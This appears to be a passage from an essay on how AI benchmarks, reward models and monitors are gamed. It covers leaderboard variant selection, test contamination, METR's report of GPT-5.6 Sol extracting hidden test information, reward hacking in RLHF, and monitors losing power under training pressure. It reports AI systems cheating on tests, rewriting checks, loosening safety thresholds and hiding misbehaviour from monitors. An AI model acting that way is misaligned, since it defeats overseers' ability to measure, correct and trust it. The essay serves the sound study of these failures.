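1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes. After n votes in close matches, chance gives a score a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. The best of 27 equal variants would therefore gain about 22 points from luck with 1,000 votes each, and about 13 with 3,000.

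Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show a difference in quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher score of two equally good copies still gains from luck.

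The size of the gain is also in dispute. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the rough formula gives. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also says they chose the spread between the simulated variants arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate is more credible for the gain from luck alone.

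Variants can also differ in ways that matter to voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. More votes would not remove whatever part of that difference is real. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best one for other purposes, or even the one that the public gets. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 version it had ranked was a model customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer.

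If every developer tested 27 variants, all scores would rise by about the same amount and the ranking would stay the same, as it does among applicants with equal gaming ability. Singh and colleagues argue that only a few favoured companies could test so many. LMArena replies that any developer may do so, as capacity allows, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard that LMArena runs. Either way, readers can't correct for the number of variants tested unless they know it.

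Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Developers can still test several unreleased variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. But the Arena now marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. If the Arena ranks a model before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

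New votes remove the effect of luck quickly only if the old votes are no longer counted. Suppose luck has raised a variant's score by 13 points after 3,000 votes, and the variant then collects 2,000 more. About 8 of the 13 points remain if the Arena pools all 5,000 votes, but none remain if it counts only the new ones. On any benchmark, a developer can likewise use half of the tasks to choose a version and report that version's score on the other half.

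### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions often appear on the web with their answers, and developers train models on web text. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the kind of problem a benchmark tests and has memorised a fifth of the benchmark's answers. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 percent. A model that can solve only 55 percent but has memorised two-fifths of the answers will score 73 percent and rank higher.

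SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was until recently a standard test of coding ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's changes. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because of contamination.

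OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns per problem. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems.

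This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them to the models, but OpenAI used another model to check for that in the strongest cases. The audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description, so they rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Scores could not have risen much further unless models passed tests that reject correct work, and one way a model can do that is by having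 seen the original fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found contamination to be rarer and milder. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after the company checked the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Reviewers using AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

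The second audit examined faulty tasks, but its figures also point to possible contamination. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70 percent from sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had lenient tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The human engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the other reviewers in 4.1 percent. Either share is too small to explain all the passes above 70 percent. The rest could come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from earlier exposure to the original code.

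A developer can also raise a score by training on questions that only resemble those on the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, so a large gain on one test need not indicate a general improvement. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

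### Scoring without doing the task

Unlike contamination, which gives a model the answers before the test, exploitation happens during the test, when the model finds a way to score without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found so much exploitation when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a reliable result.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any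 other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

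The way cheating is counted can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at day-long tasks, of which 30 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 40 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if those attempts are left out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon exaggerates these differences because it is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50 percent, and changing the results of a few long tasks can move that point by days.

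Each method also measures something different. The first estimates how long a task the model can be expected to finish within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. The second assumes that the model would have done equally well on the attempts it cheated on. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks, and a lender makes a similar mistake when it judges all applicants by those it accepted. The second method also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The third includes attempts in which nobody saw the model do the task.

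METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. The lowest estimate fits that conclusion, since it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a comparison of two models' cheating rates should use the same instructions for both.

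A second measure can help if the exploit doesn't raise it, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example. An evaluator could review the code as well as run the hidden tests.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Many training methods use a score that is itself a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model r to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model π to maximise

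average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and KL measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model π₀. A larger β keeps the language model closer to where it started.

If the reward model is imperfect, answers can eventually get worse as their reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

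One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score followed

d · (a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. KL in this case is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
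| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward the developer sees keeps rising all the way down this table. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the gold score, with the logarithm of d replacing the second d in the formula. Regressional failure with normally distributed noise wouldn't make the gold score fall, so there must have been another cause.

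Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because it limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score for any given distance.

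These results assume that the gold model is a good substitute for people. It came from the same family as the models trained on its judgments, and those judgments were perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree and can be fooled. The reward models also stayed fixed during optimisation. The general shape of the curve is therefore more trustworthy than the location of its peak, which a developer would have to find for its own system.

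*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later findings. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the apparent gain in standard training. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained the reward model with new feedback, which slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the one before.

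The survey explains these findings with what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward compresses many human aims into a single number, so very different answers can get the same reward. Training then favours whichever of them is cheapest to produce, and retraining the evaluator alongside the model may preserve their shared blind spots. The survey sorts the resulting exploits into four levels:

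- surface features, such as length or agreement with the user
- shortcuts in reasoning, such as a guessed answer with an invented explanation
- weaknesses of the evaluator, such as an AI judge's fondness for certain formatting
- the test environment itself, as when an agent rewrites the tests it has to pass

The hypothesis is a useful way to organise the findings, but the survey doesn't test it separately. Compression does no harm if answers with the same reward are equally good, so the hypothesis also requires bad answers that are easy to produce and score well. Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee", a stronger claim than experiments on particular systems can support. They also say that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. There is evidence of this for flattery, but Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger lost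 no more to over-optimisation than a smaller one. They compared only two sizes of model, both now old.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

If the true score peaks and then falls, a less thorough optimiser can do better than a perfect one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this argument for an agent with a fixed objective that rewards only outcomes. In one example, an AI system maintains software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

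They ask how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain for a perfect optimiser to be safe. The answer, in bits, is at least

(1/p) · D(s ‖ u)

Here s is the level of performance that counts as safe, and u is roughly how well the agent would do by optimising an arbitrary objective. D(s ‖ u) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities s and u, which is large if u is tiny. The remaining term, p, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the agent can't bring about most outcomes, so the objective has to specify many safe ones in case the first isn't achievable.

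The size of this requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If s is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome of a coding agent's work, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, in which case no designer could write it.

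The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment fully and finds the best strategy, and that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real systems may learn much more from human feedback than either theorem assumes.

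Marklund and colleagues then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some objective, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting without any information. A penalty for moving away from the agent's uninformed behaviour limits the optimisation, much like the KL penalty in training. The result requires that some uninformed strategies do better than others. It doesn't show how to find the right limit or how much there is to gain.

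Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The 2022 experiments are a partial counterexample, because small runs predicted where the true score would peak. But those researchers could check the gold model at any time. Developers have no such reference for many of the things they care about, and if passing the peak caused an irreversible failure, they would discover the peak too late.

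Constraining a system reduces the good it can do as well as the harm. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent works, by letting people correct it and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems cover only objectives that the designer fixes beforehand, so they don't show whether updating would avoid the problem. They also note that today's systems usually stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise a reward afterwards.

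### Keeping some measures out of training

A measure that isn't used in training is useful because training hasn't pushed the system to game it. For benchmarks, this means tasks that the developer can't train on. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find a test in their training data and filter it out. Canary strings work only if developers do the filtering. OpenAI also favours private tasks written by experts and graded by human reviewers. This is expensive, but it avoids the leaks and many of the faulty automatic tests.

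A new set of tasks can also reveal contamination in an old one. If a model scores 80 percent on the old tasks and 70 percent on new ones of equal difficulty, the difference is probably due to memorisation. By the formula for audit samples, detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 tasks in each set. Evaluators should first confirm that the sets are equally hard, for instance by testing people on both. They will also need to replace the new tasks eventually, because each use gives developers another chance to select models that happen to score well on them.

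Independent evaluators help if they can publish what they find. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, but OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that this approval was only to check for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

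The case for separation is strongest with monitors. Suppose a system misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them. The developer penalises the system in training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and alarms fall to 20. Misbehaviour may have fallen to 25 cases, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or it may still be at 100, with the monitor now catching only 20%. Training rewards both changes equally, and the alarm count can't distinguish them. An audit that was never used in training can distinguish them, but when misbehaviour is this rare, it needs about 1,700 randomly chosen tasks from before the change and another 1,700 from after it.

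METR reports that OpenAI avoided training against the chain of thought, to reduce the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI also monitored its internal use of the model extensively and told METR about incidents it found, some of which involved attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because visible bad behaviour suggests that the company would also detect something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. Outsiders can't determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

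A measure left out of the reward can still come under selection pressure. If a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms, it is selecting on the monitor, just as others select on a leaderboard. Choosing among five versions exerts much less pressure than thousands of training steps, but the pressure builds up over generations of models. A developer can reduce it by using alarms to find the cause of a problem, fixing the cause, and checking the result with a different measure. The developer will also have to leave some measures unused for long periods, even when training on them would make the next model look better.
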